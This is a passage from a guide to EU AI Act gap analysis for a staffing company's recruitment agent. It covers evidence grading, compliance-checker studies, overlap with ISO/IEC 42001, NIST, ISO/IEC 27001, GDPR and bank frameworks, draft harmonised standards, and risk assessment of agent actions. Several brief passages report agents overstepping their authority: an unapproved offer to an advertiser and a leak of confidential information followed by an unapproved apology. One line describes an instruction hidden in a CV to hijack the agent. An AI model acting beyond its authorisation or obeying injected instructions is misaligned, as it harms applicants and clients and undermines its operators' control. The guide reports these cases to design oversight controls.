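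The raters practised on 21 requirements and refined their instructions until they agreed well enough. They then sorted all 87 independently and rated their confidence in each answer, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the final category. Agreement reached 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Article | Requirements | Risk-related | Process | Documentation |
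|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

A firm that only collects documents can therefore fully meet at most 20 of the 87 requirements. The other 67 call for a working process or a property of the system, which a document can describe but not supply. The documentation requirements are concentrated in Article 13, which lists what the instructions for use must contain. Article 14 has none, so even extensive policy documents are weak evidence that a recruiter can stop the agent.

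The shares do not measure effort or importance. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are classed as process, but together they require the provider to find and treat every foreseeable risk, including risks the Act does not name. Some requirements also apply only to certain systems. For example, half of the requirements in Article 12 are specific to remote biometric identification, so they do not apply to the recruitment agent.

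The classification has weaknesses too. The raters all worked at the same institution, none had a legal background, and they agreed least on the risk-related category (0.61). They also used the Act as originally published, so anyone who reuses their list should check it against the 2026 amendment. A full register also needs lines for obligations outside Articles 9 to 15, such as quality management, deployer duties and incident reporting.

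### Grading the evidence

In a register that records only "yes" or "no", a policy from 2024 and a successful test from last week look the same. The scale below separates them. It is a working scale made for this reference and has no legal status. The last column shows the scale applied to the line on logging modifications.

| Grade | Meaning | What the assessor should ask to see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
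| 0 | Nothing | Who was asked and where they looked | Nobody knows whether the agent logs a change of model |
| 1 | Written down | The current document, its owner and the passage that covers this line | The vendor's manual promises that the agent logs such changes |
| 2 | In place | The live setting, recent records and the person who operates the control | The log has an entry for last month's model update |
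| 3 | Shown to work on this agent | A dated test with the agent's version, its tools, the steps, and the expected and actual results | The vendor changes the model in a test copy, and the assessor finds the change and its approver in the log |

The grades are cumulative, so a checklist line graded 3 also has the document and the working control that the lower grades require. A developer's one-off demonstration is not enough if nobody operates the control day to day.

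The scale builds on a distinction in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) between two ways of verifying a requirement: controls, which cover processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. The paper treats the two as complementary and does not rank them. But all seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, including the one that confirms an operator can take over at any time. An assessor could complete that check by reading a procedure, whereas Grade 3 requires someone to take over from the agent being assessed while it is working.

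The scale applies slightly differently to documentation requirements, because the law demands the document itself. Instructions for use score 1 if they exist only as a draft on the provider's server, 2 if deployers have received them, and 3 if someone has compared them with the running agent and found them accurate.

A grade applies only to the version the assessor examined. If the vendor adds a tool or replaces the model, the affected lines drop from 3 to 2 until someone repeats the tests. An assessor who is unsure between two grades should choose the lower one, because an overrated line gets no owner or deadline. A line graded 3 may still not meet the Act's requirements, because the test may have been too easy or the analyst may have misread the duty.

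### Missing controls, paper controls and controls that miss the agent's actions

The grade shows how strong the evidence is, but to choose a remedy the firm also needs to know what has gone wrong.

A *missing control* is the simplest case. For example, if the staffing company has no way to suspend its agent, someone must build or buy one.

A *paper control* exists only in a document. For example, company policy might require a recruiter to review every rejection when no recruiter has time to do it. The firm then has to free up staff time or change the workflow, because another policy would not help.

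Sometimes a control works well for ordinary AI but does not cover what an agent does. Suppose the company used to run a CV-scoring tool, and an analyst still samples its scores each month to check for bias. The new agent uses the same scores but also sends rejections within seconds. The monthly check is still sound, well documented and run by a competent person, but it would not detect an email sent to the wrong applicant, so the company must extend the control to the agent's actions.

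Gaps of this last kind are the easiest to miss, because the control may deserve a 2 or 3 for the systems it was designed for. Logging often has the same problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent's audit trail must let someone reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions as well as the model's output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that if several agents share the work, no single log captures the complete decision.

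The analyst can use the inventory of external actions to find these gaps. For each action, the analyst picks one real instance, such as a rejection email from last week, and asks which control could have stopped it, where the firm recorded it and who would have noticed a mistake. If the only answers concern the score, the firm has no working control over the email.

### What automated tools can do

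Many firms will start with a free online checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) collected 45 of these tools in September 2025 and examined 12 in detail. The study ran six invented scenarios, including a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight tools that use questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

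The checkers mostly help with classification. Ten of the 12 covered the prohibited practices and the high-risk categories, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the European Commission's own, covered none of those articles. No tool checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, and only four of the eight questionnaire tools determined whether the user was a provider or a deployer. On average, about 65% of the sentences in a checker's report contained hedging words such as "may". A chatbot-style checker classified the same system as prohibited when the checker used one underlying model and as high-risk when it used another.

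Tao and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of compliance. The concern is fair, but some of the checkers offer only a risk class, so leaving out Articles 9 to 15 fits their purpose. The study measured which articles the tools covered but did not establish the legally correct answer for every report. The tools may also have changed since 2025.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that goes further and tries to identify the exact gap. The tool reads a firm's completed compliance questionnaire and looks for 20 types of gap in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. Fixed rules handle the clear answers, for instance by comparing a stated log retention period with the legal minimum of six months. A language model handles the ambiguous answers and checks whether another answer removes the gap. A second stage ranks possible remedies.

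Driouich and colleagues tested the tool on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. The tool scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real gaps found with the share of reported gaps that are real. The strongest competitor, GPT-4o with a few worked examples, scored 0.533. The tool found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised eight false alarms, while GPT-4o found 24 gaps and raised 29 false alarms. On average, 87% of the tool's top five remedies for each gap were relevant.

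These results are promising, but they come from a small test and provide little evidence about agents. The nine systems included image recognition, ranking and chatbots, but no agents. The test contained no data governance gaps, and Driouich and colleagues did not formally measure how far the two experts agreed.

The tool's legal basis also needs checking. It cites an Article 9(1)(f), but Article 9(1) of the adopted Act is a single sentence without lettered points. It also reports a logging gap when "mandatory" fields such as an operator ID are missing, though the Act does not prescribe these fields for most systems. A firm could therefore spend money closing a gap that has no basis in the law. More fundamentally, the tool relies on the firm's own description of itself. If the staffing company answers that recruiters can stop the agent, but the stop button does not work, the tool cannot detect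 the error.

AI can also help write the checklist items. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues built a tool that reads a system's documentation and generates requirements that cite the Act. It generated 250 requirements for two open-source systems. Specialists in AI ethics, not lawyers, rated 37 of them, and a majority judged each one correct and complete against the provisions it cited. They did not check whether the tool had overlooked any provisions.

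Most of the experts' criticism concerned provisions that are optional or conditional. In two cases, one expert objected that the tool had turned an option into an obligation. A second AI model also judged the requirements, but it agreed with the experts no more often than if it had rated everything highly, so it would be a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

Automated tools are therefore most useful for drafting checklist lines and sorting documents. A person with legal knowledge should confirm each line's duty-holder and condition, and someone has to examine the agent before any line is scored 3.

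### Mistakes in matching evidence to lines

The analyst next reviews the firm's existing evidence, including any produced for a framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, and counts it toward the checklist items it supports. Three mistakes at this stage make a firm look better prepared than it is.

One mistake is to match a document to an article by title instead of by duty. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) separates several duties that concern logs. Article 12, "Record-keeping", requires a system that can record events, while Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A "log retention policy" is evidence for the duties in Articles 19 and 26(6), although it seems to fit the title of Article 12. It does not show that the agent records anything useful.

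Human oversight under Article 14 is another separate duty. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the literal wording of the recording duty without showing that anyone could oversee the system. The analyst should therefore compare the evidence with the line's object and proof, whatever the document is called.

Another mistake is to count one policy many times. A 12-page AI policy with a paragraph each on risk, data, oversight and security can end up as evidence for 50 lines. The register then looks full, although the firm has one document and perhaps no working controls. A document may support several lines, but each entry should cite the passage that meets that line's duty. If the passage only states that the company "ensures appropriate oversight", the entry should score at most 1. Sorting the register by document shows how many lines rely on the same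 one.

The last mistake is to report a single coverage percentage. A provider that met all 60 of the process and documentation requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues identified, but none of the 27 risk-related ones, would have 69% coverage and could still have biased data and an agent that nobody can stop. The percentage also depends on how the analyst divides the law into checklist lines. If point (a) of Article 12(2) is split into two lines, a log that fails only to record model changes meets three of the article's four lines, or 75%. If point (a) is kept as one line, the same log meets two of three, or 67%.

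Management should see how many lines are at each grade for each article, instead of a percentage. It should also see a list of every line graded 0 or 1 and every line whose control does not reach the agent's actions, whatever its grade.

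## What ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and other frameworks already cover

Most firms already have some evidence when they start a gap register, usually from one of five frameworks: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, data protection impact assessments and, in banks, model risk management. All five can save work, but none satisfies a whole article of the Act for a particular agent, so the analyst has to know which register entries each framework can support.

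### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. It applies to organisations that build, sell or use AI. Its main clauses require management to set a policy, assess risks, train staff, run internal audits and correct failures. Annex A adds 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The organisation compares its own controls with that list and writes a "statement of applicability", recording the controls it uses and justifying any it leaves out.

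The staffing company can reuse much of this as a deployer. One control requires the company to use an AI system according to its intended uses and documentation, which is close to the deployer's duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions for use. Training records help show that the people assigned to oversight are competent. If the company were the provider, its internal audits, document control and management reviews would help it meet Article 17.

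The analyst should first read the certificate's scope, because the firm chooses it. A certificate that covers "AI analytics services at head office" is not evidence about a recruitment agent in the branches. The analyst should then read the statement of applicability, because the firm may have excluded the control that a line of the gap analysis needs.

Even within scope, many controls let the firm decide how to meet them. Under the control on event logs, the firm chooses at which stages of the system's life to keep logs, with use as the minimum. A log of logins and error messages could satisfy that control and still fail the four lines on Article 12(2). Auditors also usually check only a sample of a firm's systems, so the company still needs records and tests from the recruitment agent itself to score 2 or 3 on the evidence scale.

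The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that ISO/IEC 42001 helps to set up a management system, but that its goals and definitions are "not aligned" with the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard.

### Whose risks ISO/IEC 42001 manages

The mismatch could arise because ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the Act protects people outside it. If that were right, a firm's risk assessments under the standard would be of almost no use in meeting Article 9.

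That contrast is too sharp, because ISO/IEC 42001 also covers harm to people and societies. Clause 6.1.2 requires the firm to assess the potential consequences of risks for the organisation, individuals and societies. Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate assessment of the system's impact on people and societies, which must consider its intended use and foreseeable misuse. Clause 8.4 requires the firm to carry out this impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Four controls in Annex A also address these impacts, and the accompanying guidance suggests considering areas such as fairness, health and safety, and human rights.

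ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act differ more in what the firm must do with the results. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to take the impact assessment into account, but lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose the staffing company finds that its agent ranks older applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones. It could record the finding, accept the risk under its own criteria and have a complete file for the auditor. Article 9 of the Act gives a provider less freedom. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. An authority can later disagree with that judgement.

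An impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 is therefore evidence that the firm looked for harm to applicants. The analyst should credit it on the lines about identifying risks and separately grade the lines about reducing them. The firm's description of the system also matters, because an assessment that covers "a tool that scores CVs" probably leaves out the harm an agent can do by sending emails.

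### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It groups 72 outcomes under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability, and *Map* covers the system's purpose, setting and likely effects. *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers treating risks, including after launch. A companion document from July 2024 lists further suggested actions for generative AI.

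NIST counts harm to people and society as well as to organisations, so its notion of risk is close to the Act's. Some of the outcomes in its framework also match the Act's requirements for the system more closely than a management standard does. One is that the firm measures performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, which supports Article 15. Another is that the firm has working mechanisms to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. A firm that achieved this outcome for its recruitment agent would have much of what it needs for the stop control under Article 14.

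Firms can follow the NIST framework to any depth they like because it has no pass mark or compulsory core, so two firms that both "align with NIST" may have done very different things. A claim of alignment in a vendor's brochure deserves a score of 0 until the vendor produces the test report or procedure behind it.

Firms often try to relate one framework to another with a crosswalk, a table that matches their provisions. NIST publishes several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including one with ISO/IEC 42001. Another compares the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI with the EU AI Act, but it dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal and its wording differed from the law adopted in 2024. Anyone using a crosswalk should check which version of each text it is based on.

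A crosswalk also tends to repeat, on a large scale, the mistake of matching documents to articles by title. It helps the analyst find documents, but the analyst still has to compare each one with the checklist line.

### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for information security, and more firms are certified to it than to an AI standard. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it combines a management system with a list of controls. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, which protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

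These controls already govern the accounts, keys and software connections that an agent relies on. Access reviews, supplier checks and protection against log tampering count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The same records help deployers meet their duty to keep logs. A firm with a working security incident process also has people on call who could investigate a failing agent.

Article 15 also names attacks specific to AI, such as manipulating training data or feeding a model inputs designed to make it err. For example, a job applicant can hide an instruction to the agent in a CV. This attack requires no stolen password or break-in, because the agent is supposed to read the file and acts through accounts it has permission to use. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor could therefore find every access right in order and miss the attack.

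The certificate also does not cover harm that involves no security failure. For example, the agent may reject good candidates because of biased data even while the information remains confidential, intact and available.

### Data protection impact assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry it out. When a recruitment agent is bought from a vendor, the controller is normally the employer or agency that uses it. The staffing company will almost certainly need an assessment, because its agent evaluates people systematically and the output can keep them from getting a job.

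The GDPR's data protection impact assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies risks to people and sets out measures against them. Of the five frameworks, this one focuses most directly on the individual applicant. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers are to use the provider's instructions when they write the assessment, and Article 27 allows a fundamental rights impact assessment to complement it instead of repeating it. Since Article 27 rarely binds a private staffing company, the GDPR assessment would often be the only one such a company needs.

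A GDPR assessment usually covers the deployer's processing of applicants' data, but not the data the vendor used to train the system, and it will not show that the agent's rankings are accurate. Firms write it before launch, so it describes planned measures. A statement such as "A recruiter will review all rejections" therefore scores 1. The analyst can go through the planned measures and check each one, which should by now have an owner, a setting or a record.

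### Model risk management in banks

Banks have long had rules for models that estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower will default. SR 11-7, guidance that US supervisors issued in 2011, shaped the practice well beyond the United States. A bank that follows it keeps an inventory of its models, documents each model's assumptions and limits, has each model validated by people who did not build it, and compares the model's predictions with what later happens.

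This discipline often produces the best test evidence of the five. An independent validation report on a credit-scoring model could score 3 on the accuracy lines under Article 15 if it uses recent data and records failures.

Under Article 17(4) of the Act, a financial institution that must follow EU financial rules on internal governance meets most of its quality management duty as a provider by complying with those rules. It must still meet the Act's own requirements for the risk management system under Article 9, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26(5) treats a bank's duty to monitor the systems it deploys in a similar way. Both provisions apply to governance that EU financial law requires, so a bank should identify the rule it relies on rather than just cite its model policy.

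Model risk management fits agents less well, because it treats a model as something that turns inputs into an estimate. A bank's lending agent, for example, might obtain a credit score, ask the applicant for missing documents and send the refusal. The validators may have tested the score thoroughly without checking whether the agent asks for the right documents or writes to the right person.

### The five frameworks against the Act

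In the table, "full" would mean that a firm that followed the framework properly had met every line under that article. "Partial" means the framework normally yields evidence for some lines, and "none" means it yields little or no usable evidence. The marks are judgements about a typical, well-run implementation and have no legal force.

| Article | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 27001 | GDPR assessment | Bank model risk management |
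|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| 10 Data | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| 11 Technical documentation | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| 12 Record-keeping | Partial | None | Partial | None | None |
| 13 Information for deployers | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| 14 Human oversight | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
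| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| 17 Quality management | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| 26 Use | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 27 Fundamental rights | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| 72 Post-market monitoring | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| 73 Serious incidents | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |

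No cell is rated "full". Article 17 for banks comes closest because the law itself grants the credit, but the three exclusions keep the rating at "partial". Vendors of compliance software may well rate ISO/IEC 42001 as "full" on Article 17, since both concern management systems. That rating is hard to defend because the Commission considers the standard misaligned with Article 17 and has requested a separate one.

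Other cells could reasonably go the other way:

- *ISO/IEC 27001 on Article 9.* A security risk assessment does find some threats that could hurt applicants. It gets "none" because it starts from the loss of information, so the harm to people appears only by accident.
- *NIST on Article 12.* The framework asks firms to monitor systems in use, which is hard to do without logs. But it has no outcome that requires the system itself to record events automatically.
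- *The GDPR assessment on Article 10.* The mark assumes that the deployer wrote it. A provider that assessed its own training data would have partial evidence.
- *Model risk management on Article 14.* Validators challenge a model before the bank uses it and at intervals afterwards. Article 14 is about someone being able to step in while the system is running.

Five "partial" ratings for a requirement do not add up to "full" coverage, because the frameworks often cover the same part of it. For example, a firm can use each framework to produce a document that assigns responsibility for an AI system, but the five documents would not show that the system's stop button works.

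### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

EN 18286:2026, "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", is the European standard that the Commission requested for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* introduces it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal.

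The standard is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft released for comment in October 2025, shows its structure, although the published version may differ. The draft first covers identifying the legal requirements and writing a strategy for meeting them, then management's responsibilities, planning, staff and other resources. A long part on "product realization" covers an AI system from first idea through design, testing, data management and documentation. The part on operation covers suppliers, changes to the system, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. The last part covers reviews and improvement.

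Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm sets objectives for its AI and manages the AI to meet them. Draft EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so an auditor using it has to ask about compliance with the Act.

#### What the presumption covers

According to the European Commission, a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the provider does not comply. Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the Act. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, and the presumption covers at most the provisions listed there. CEN-CENELEC identifies Article 17 as the main one.

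EN 18286 gives no presumption that a particular agent meets Articles 9 to 15, for which the Commission requested separate standards. A provider can satisfy the clause on testing, with a plan, a responsible engineer and a signed report, even if the tests show that the agent fails. A firm that is only a deployer can use the standard only as something to ask the vendor about.

Providers should also have a lawyer read the current Article 40(1), which creates the presumption of conformity. As adopted in 2024, the presumption covered the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. Read strictly, that wording means that following EN 18286 would be very good evidence of compliance with Article 17 but would not formally shift the burden of proof.

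No certificate is necessary. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so the important thing is that their quality management system follows the standard. A certificate could still reassure customers.

#### What a firm with ISO/IEC 42001 has to add

A provider certified to ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again. The CEN-CENELEC draft allows a provider to build the requirements into its existing processes, and includes an annex that matches its clauses with ISO/IEC 42001. The table combines the draft's subjects with the duties in Article 17 to show what a certified provider usually needs to add.

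| Subject | What ISO/IEC 42001 usually leaves the firm with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A management system for the activities the firm chose | Coverage of every high-risk system it provides |
| Legal strategy | A general list of laws that affect its AI | A written plan for meeting the Act, including the conformity assessment route |
| Design and testing | General life-cycle controls | Procedures and records for designing, testing and approving each high-risk system |
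| Changes | Rules for approving changes | A way to decide whether a new model or tool is a substantial modification |
| Monitoring | Checks on systems in operation | A post-market monitoring system that meets Article 72 |
| Incidents | A plan for informing users | A procedure for reporting to the authorities within the legal deadlines |
| Authorities | Contact as needed | Named people and a procedure for dealing with regulators |

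For a vendor of recruitment agents, meeting the requirements in the row on changes will probably take the most work. Each time its engineers change the agent, someone has to compare the change with those planned for in the conformity assessment, and a yearly management review is too infrequent.

### The standards that are not finished

EN 18286 covers the organisation, while the standards for the system itself are still in preparation. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards portal published in July 2026, shows how the committee has divided the work. The catalogue entries and drafts in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026) add details. The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and an enquiry is the stage at which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on it.

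| Subject | Draft | Article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft text available since July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development in July 2026 |
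| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | 15 | No longer under that number |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Sent out for enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

The division of prEN 18229 into parts changed during 2026, so part numbers can mislead. Nannini and colleagues worked from January drafts, in which Part 1 covered logging, transparency and oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and oversight each had their own part. The Portail Qualité list includes no general standard for accuracy and robustness, only narrower ones such as a standard for evaluating computer vision. The list covers only major projects, so the general work may well continue under another number. If a vendor claims to follow "prEN 18229-2", it is worth asking for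 the date of the draft.

#### Faster publication and its price

The committee is working under an exceptional procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the standards bodies publish it without the usual formal vote. They leave the comments for the next version, which the committee starts work on immediately. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026, a target that the January date for cybersecurity already misses.

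The first editions may contain problems that reviewers have raised but nobody has fixed, and second editions could follow soon. The gap register should therefore state which edition each piece of evidence is based on.

The Commission also reviews each published standard before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286. If the cybersecurity standard is published on 12 January 2027 and its review takes as long, the presumption of conformity will be available from mid-April, less than eight months before the duties for Annex III systems apply. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on one standard, and a standard that sets technical requirements could take longer to review than one about management.

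#### The Ombudsman's request

Outsiders have found it hard to learn what these standards will require. Nannini and colleagues could describe only the publicly known scope of most drafts because the texts were confidential. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that private bodies were writing potentially far-reaching rules and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process open, inclusive and accountable.

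The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. This request is the headline of the Ombudsman's news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

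The standards bodies do not have to follow the suggestions, which are unlikely to change drafts already at an advanced stage. A firm that wants to influence the second editions can apply to join the work through its national standards body.

### Working without the standards

A provider can start work on compliance now, because the Act's requirements are law and a standard is only one way to meet them. For each requirement without a harmonised standard, the provider chooses a method, records why it is adequate for the agent (as Article 17 requires) and tests the result.

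Draft European standards that have reached the enquiry stage are on sale and can supply ideas for tests. The register should treat them as drafts, because an entry supported only by "complies with prEN 18228" carries no presumption of conformity and the final text may differ. International standards can also supply ideas for tests, particularly where European standards are likely to borrow from them. One example is ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, which was itself still in development in July 2026.

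Marking every line that a coming standard will affect also helps, because when the standard appears, someone can compare it with the method in use and review only the differences. If the standards do not arrive, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which carry a similar presumption of conformity. Providers should therefore monitor both the standards and any common specifications.

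Assessments differ on how well the finished standards will deal with agents. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and they expect the drafts on oversight and cybersecurity to deal with systems that take several steps and call tools. But they also cite a report by the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also find that researchers published the main catalogues of attacks on agents after the drafting cycle for prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, so the January working documents did not reflect them. A provider that waits for this standard and fully complies with it could still miss well-known attacks.

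### Frameworks written for agents

Two government efforts address agents directly. Both come from outside the EU, and they are at very different stages.

#### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use agents, and it has four parts.

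The first part asks firms to assess and limit risks before deployment by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools, data and freedom of action. The second, on human accountability, asks them to divide responsibility among everyone involved and define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. It also asks them to guard against reviewers who approve everything out of habit. The third covers technical controls, including gradual rollout, monitoring, and tests of whether the agent carries out tasks correctly, follows policy and uses its tools properly. The fourth asks firms to tell users what the agent can do and to train them.

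This guidance is useful where the older frameworks are weak, because it focuses on controlling the agent's actions. If the staffing company applied it, someone would have to decide whether the agent may send rejections on its own or must get approval first. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor a GDPR assessment requires that decision. The analyst can turn the advice into entries for the proof column, such as a test in which the agent tries to email a candidate without the required approval.

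Singapore's framework does not cover large parts of the Act, however. Singapore wrote it for its own purposes, so it has no equivalent of the EU's technical documentation, declaration of conformity or reports to national authorities. It gives little guidance on the quality of training data, which Article 10 covers. It also leaves each firm to set thresholds, such as how often a reviewer must catch a bad rejection for the checkpoint to count as effective. Following it brings no presumption of conformity with the Act. In the table above, it would score "partial" on Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26, with stronger evidence for agents than most of the other partial scores.

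#### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has three strands: supporting industry-led standards and the US role in international standards bodies, encouraging open protocols that let agents work with other software, and researching agent security and identity.

The early work focused on security. NIST asked the public for information on threats to agents and ways to counter them, and its cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. In a separate project, NIST had already proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions for single agents and several agents working together.

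The initiative is a programme for producing standards and guidance, so a firm cannot comply with it as it can follow the AI Risk Management Framework. A vendor's participation shows interest in the subject but is not evidence about its product. The work could in time help with the cybersecurity requirements under Article 15, especially in establishing whose authority an agent acts under when it opens a file or sends a message. A common protocol might also make it easier to keep consistent logs across different vendors' tools.

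For a firm with a December 2027 deadline, the practical choice is to keep its existing management system, extend it towards EN 18286 if the firm is a provider, and adopt Singapore's checkpoints and tests for the agent's actions. The firm will still need evidence from the agent itself for Articles 9 to 15.

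## Gaps in risk assessment, testing and data

A firm with a good governance framework can usually produce a risk register, a test report and a data policy, but these documents tend to describe a system that takes an input and returns an answer. An agent also acts on its answers, works through many steps and gathers new information while it runs, so the documents leave gaps under Articles 9, 15 and 10.

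### Risk assessment: from wrong outputs to harmful actions

*Article 9*, as worded on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The risk that remains after the provider's measures must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The usual evidence of risk assessment is a risk register that lists wrong outputs, such as "inaccurate score" or "biased ranking". The harm from an agent's wrong output, however, depends on what the agent does next. If the staffing company's agent misreads a CV while drafting a summary, the mistake wastes a minute of a recruiter's time, but the applicant may lose a job if the agent then sends a rejection.

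An agent can also cause harm without getting any facts wrong. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces where language models played the colleagues. In one task, an agent working as a TV programming director offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent had no authority to make the offer, and a later correction could not take it back. A register of wrong outputs has no obvious place for this kind of failure.

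To find such risks, the analyst can start from the external actions in the agent inventory. For each tool, the analyst asks what it can change, whom the change would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

| Tool | What it can change | Who is affected | Can someone undo it? | Harm to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applicant files | Nothing directly | Applicants | Not once the agent has passed details on | The agent uses or reveals details that have nothing to do with the job |
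| Updating an application's status | Who stays in the running | Applicants | Yes, until someone else gets the job | A qualified person disappears from the recruiters' view |
| Calendar | Interview times | Applicants, managers | Usually | The agent cancels an interview when the applicant is already on the way |
| Email | What people outside the company believe | Applicants, clients | No | A rejection goes to the wrong person, or to 300 people at once |

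The column on undoing an action should show whether people can undo it in practice. A recruiter can reverse a status change with one click, but only after noticing it. If nobody notices until the company has filled the vacancy, reversing the change no longer helps the applicant.

The analyst then looks at combinations, because tools that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Four tools make six pairs, which someone can review in an afternoon. Ten tools make 45, so it makes sense to start with pairs in which one tool reads private information or makes a judgement and the other sends something out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a startup's agent that disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. For the staffing company, the pair "read applicant files" and "email" carries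 a similar risk.

The order of the agent's actions also matters. If the agent books an interview and the email tool then fails, a manager waits for an applicant who never received an invitation. The analyst can take longer sequences of actions from the agent's logs, starting with the most common ones.

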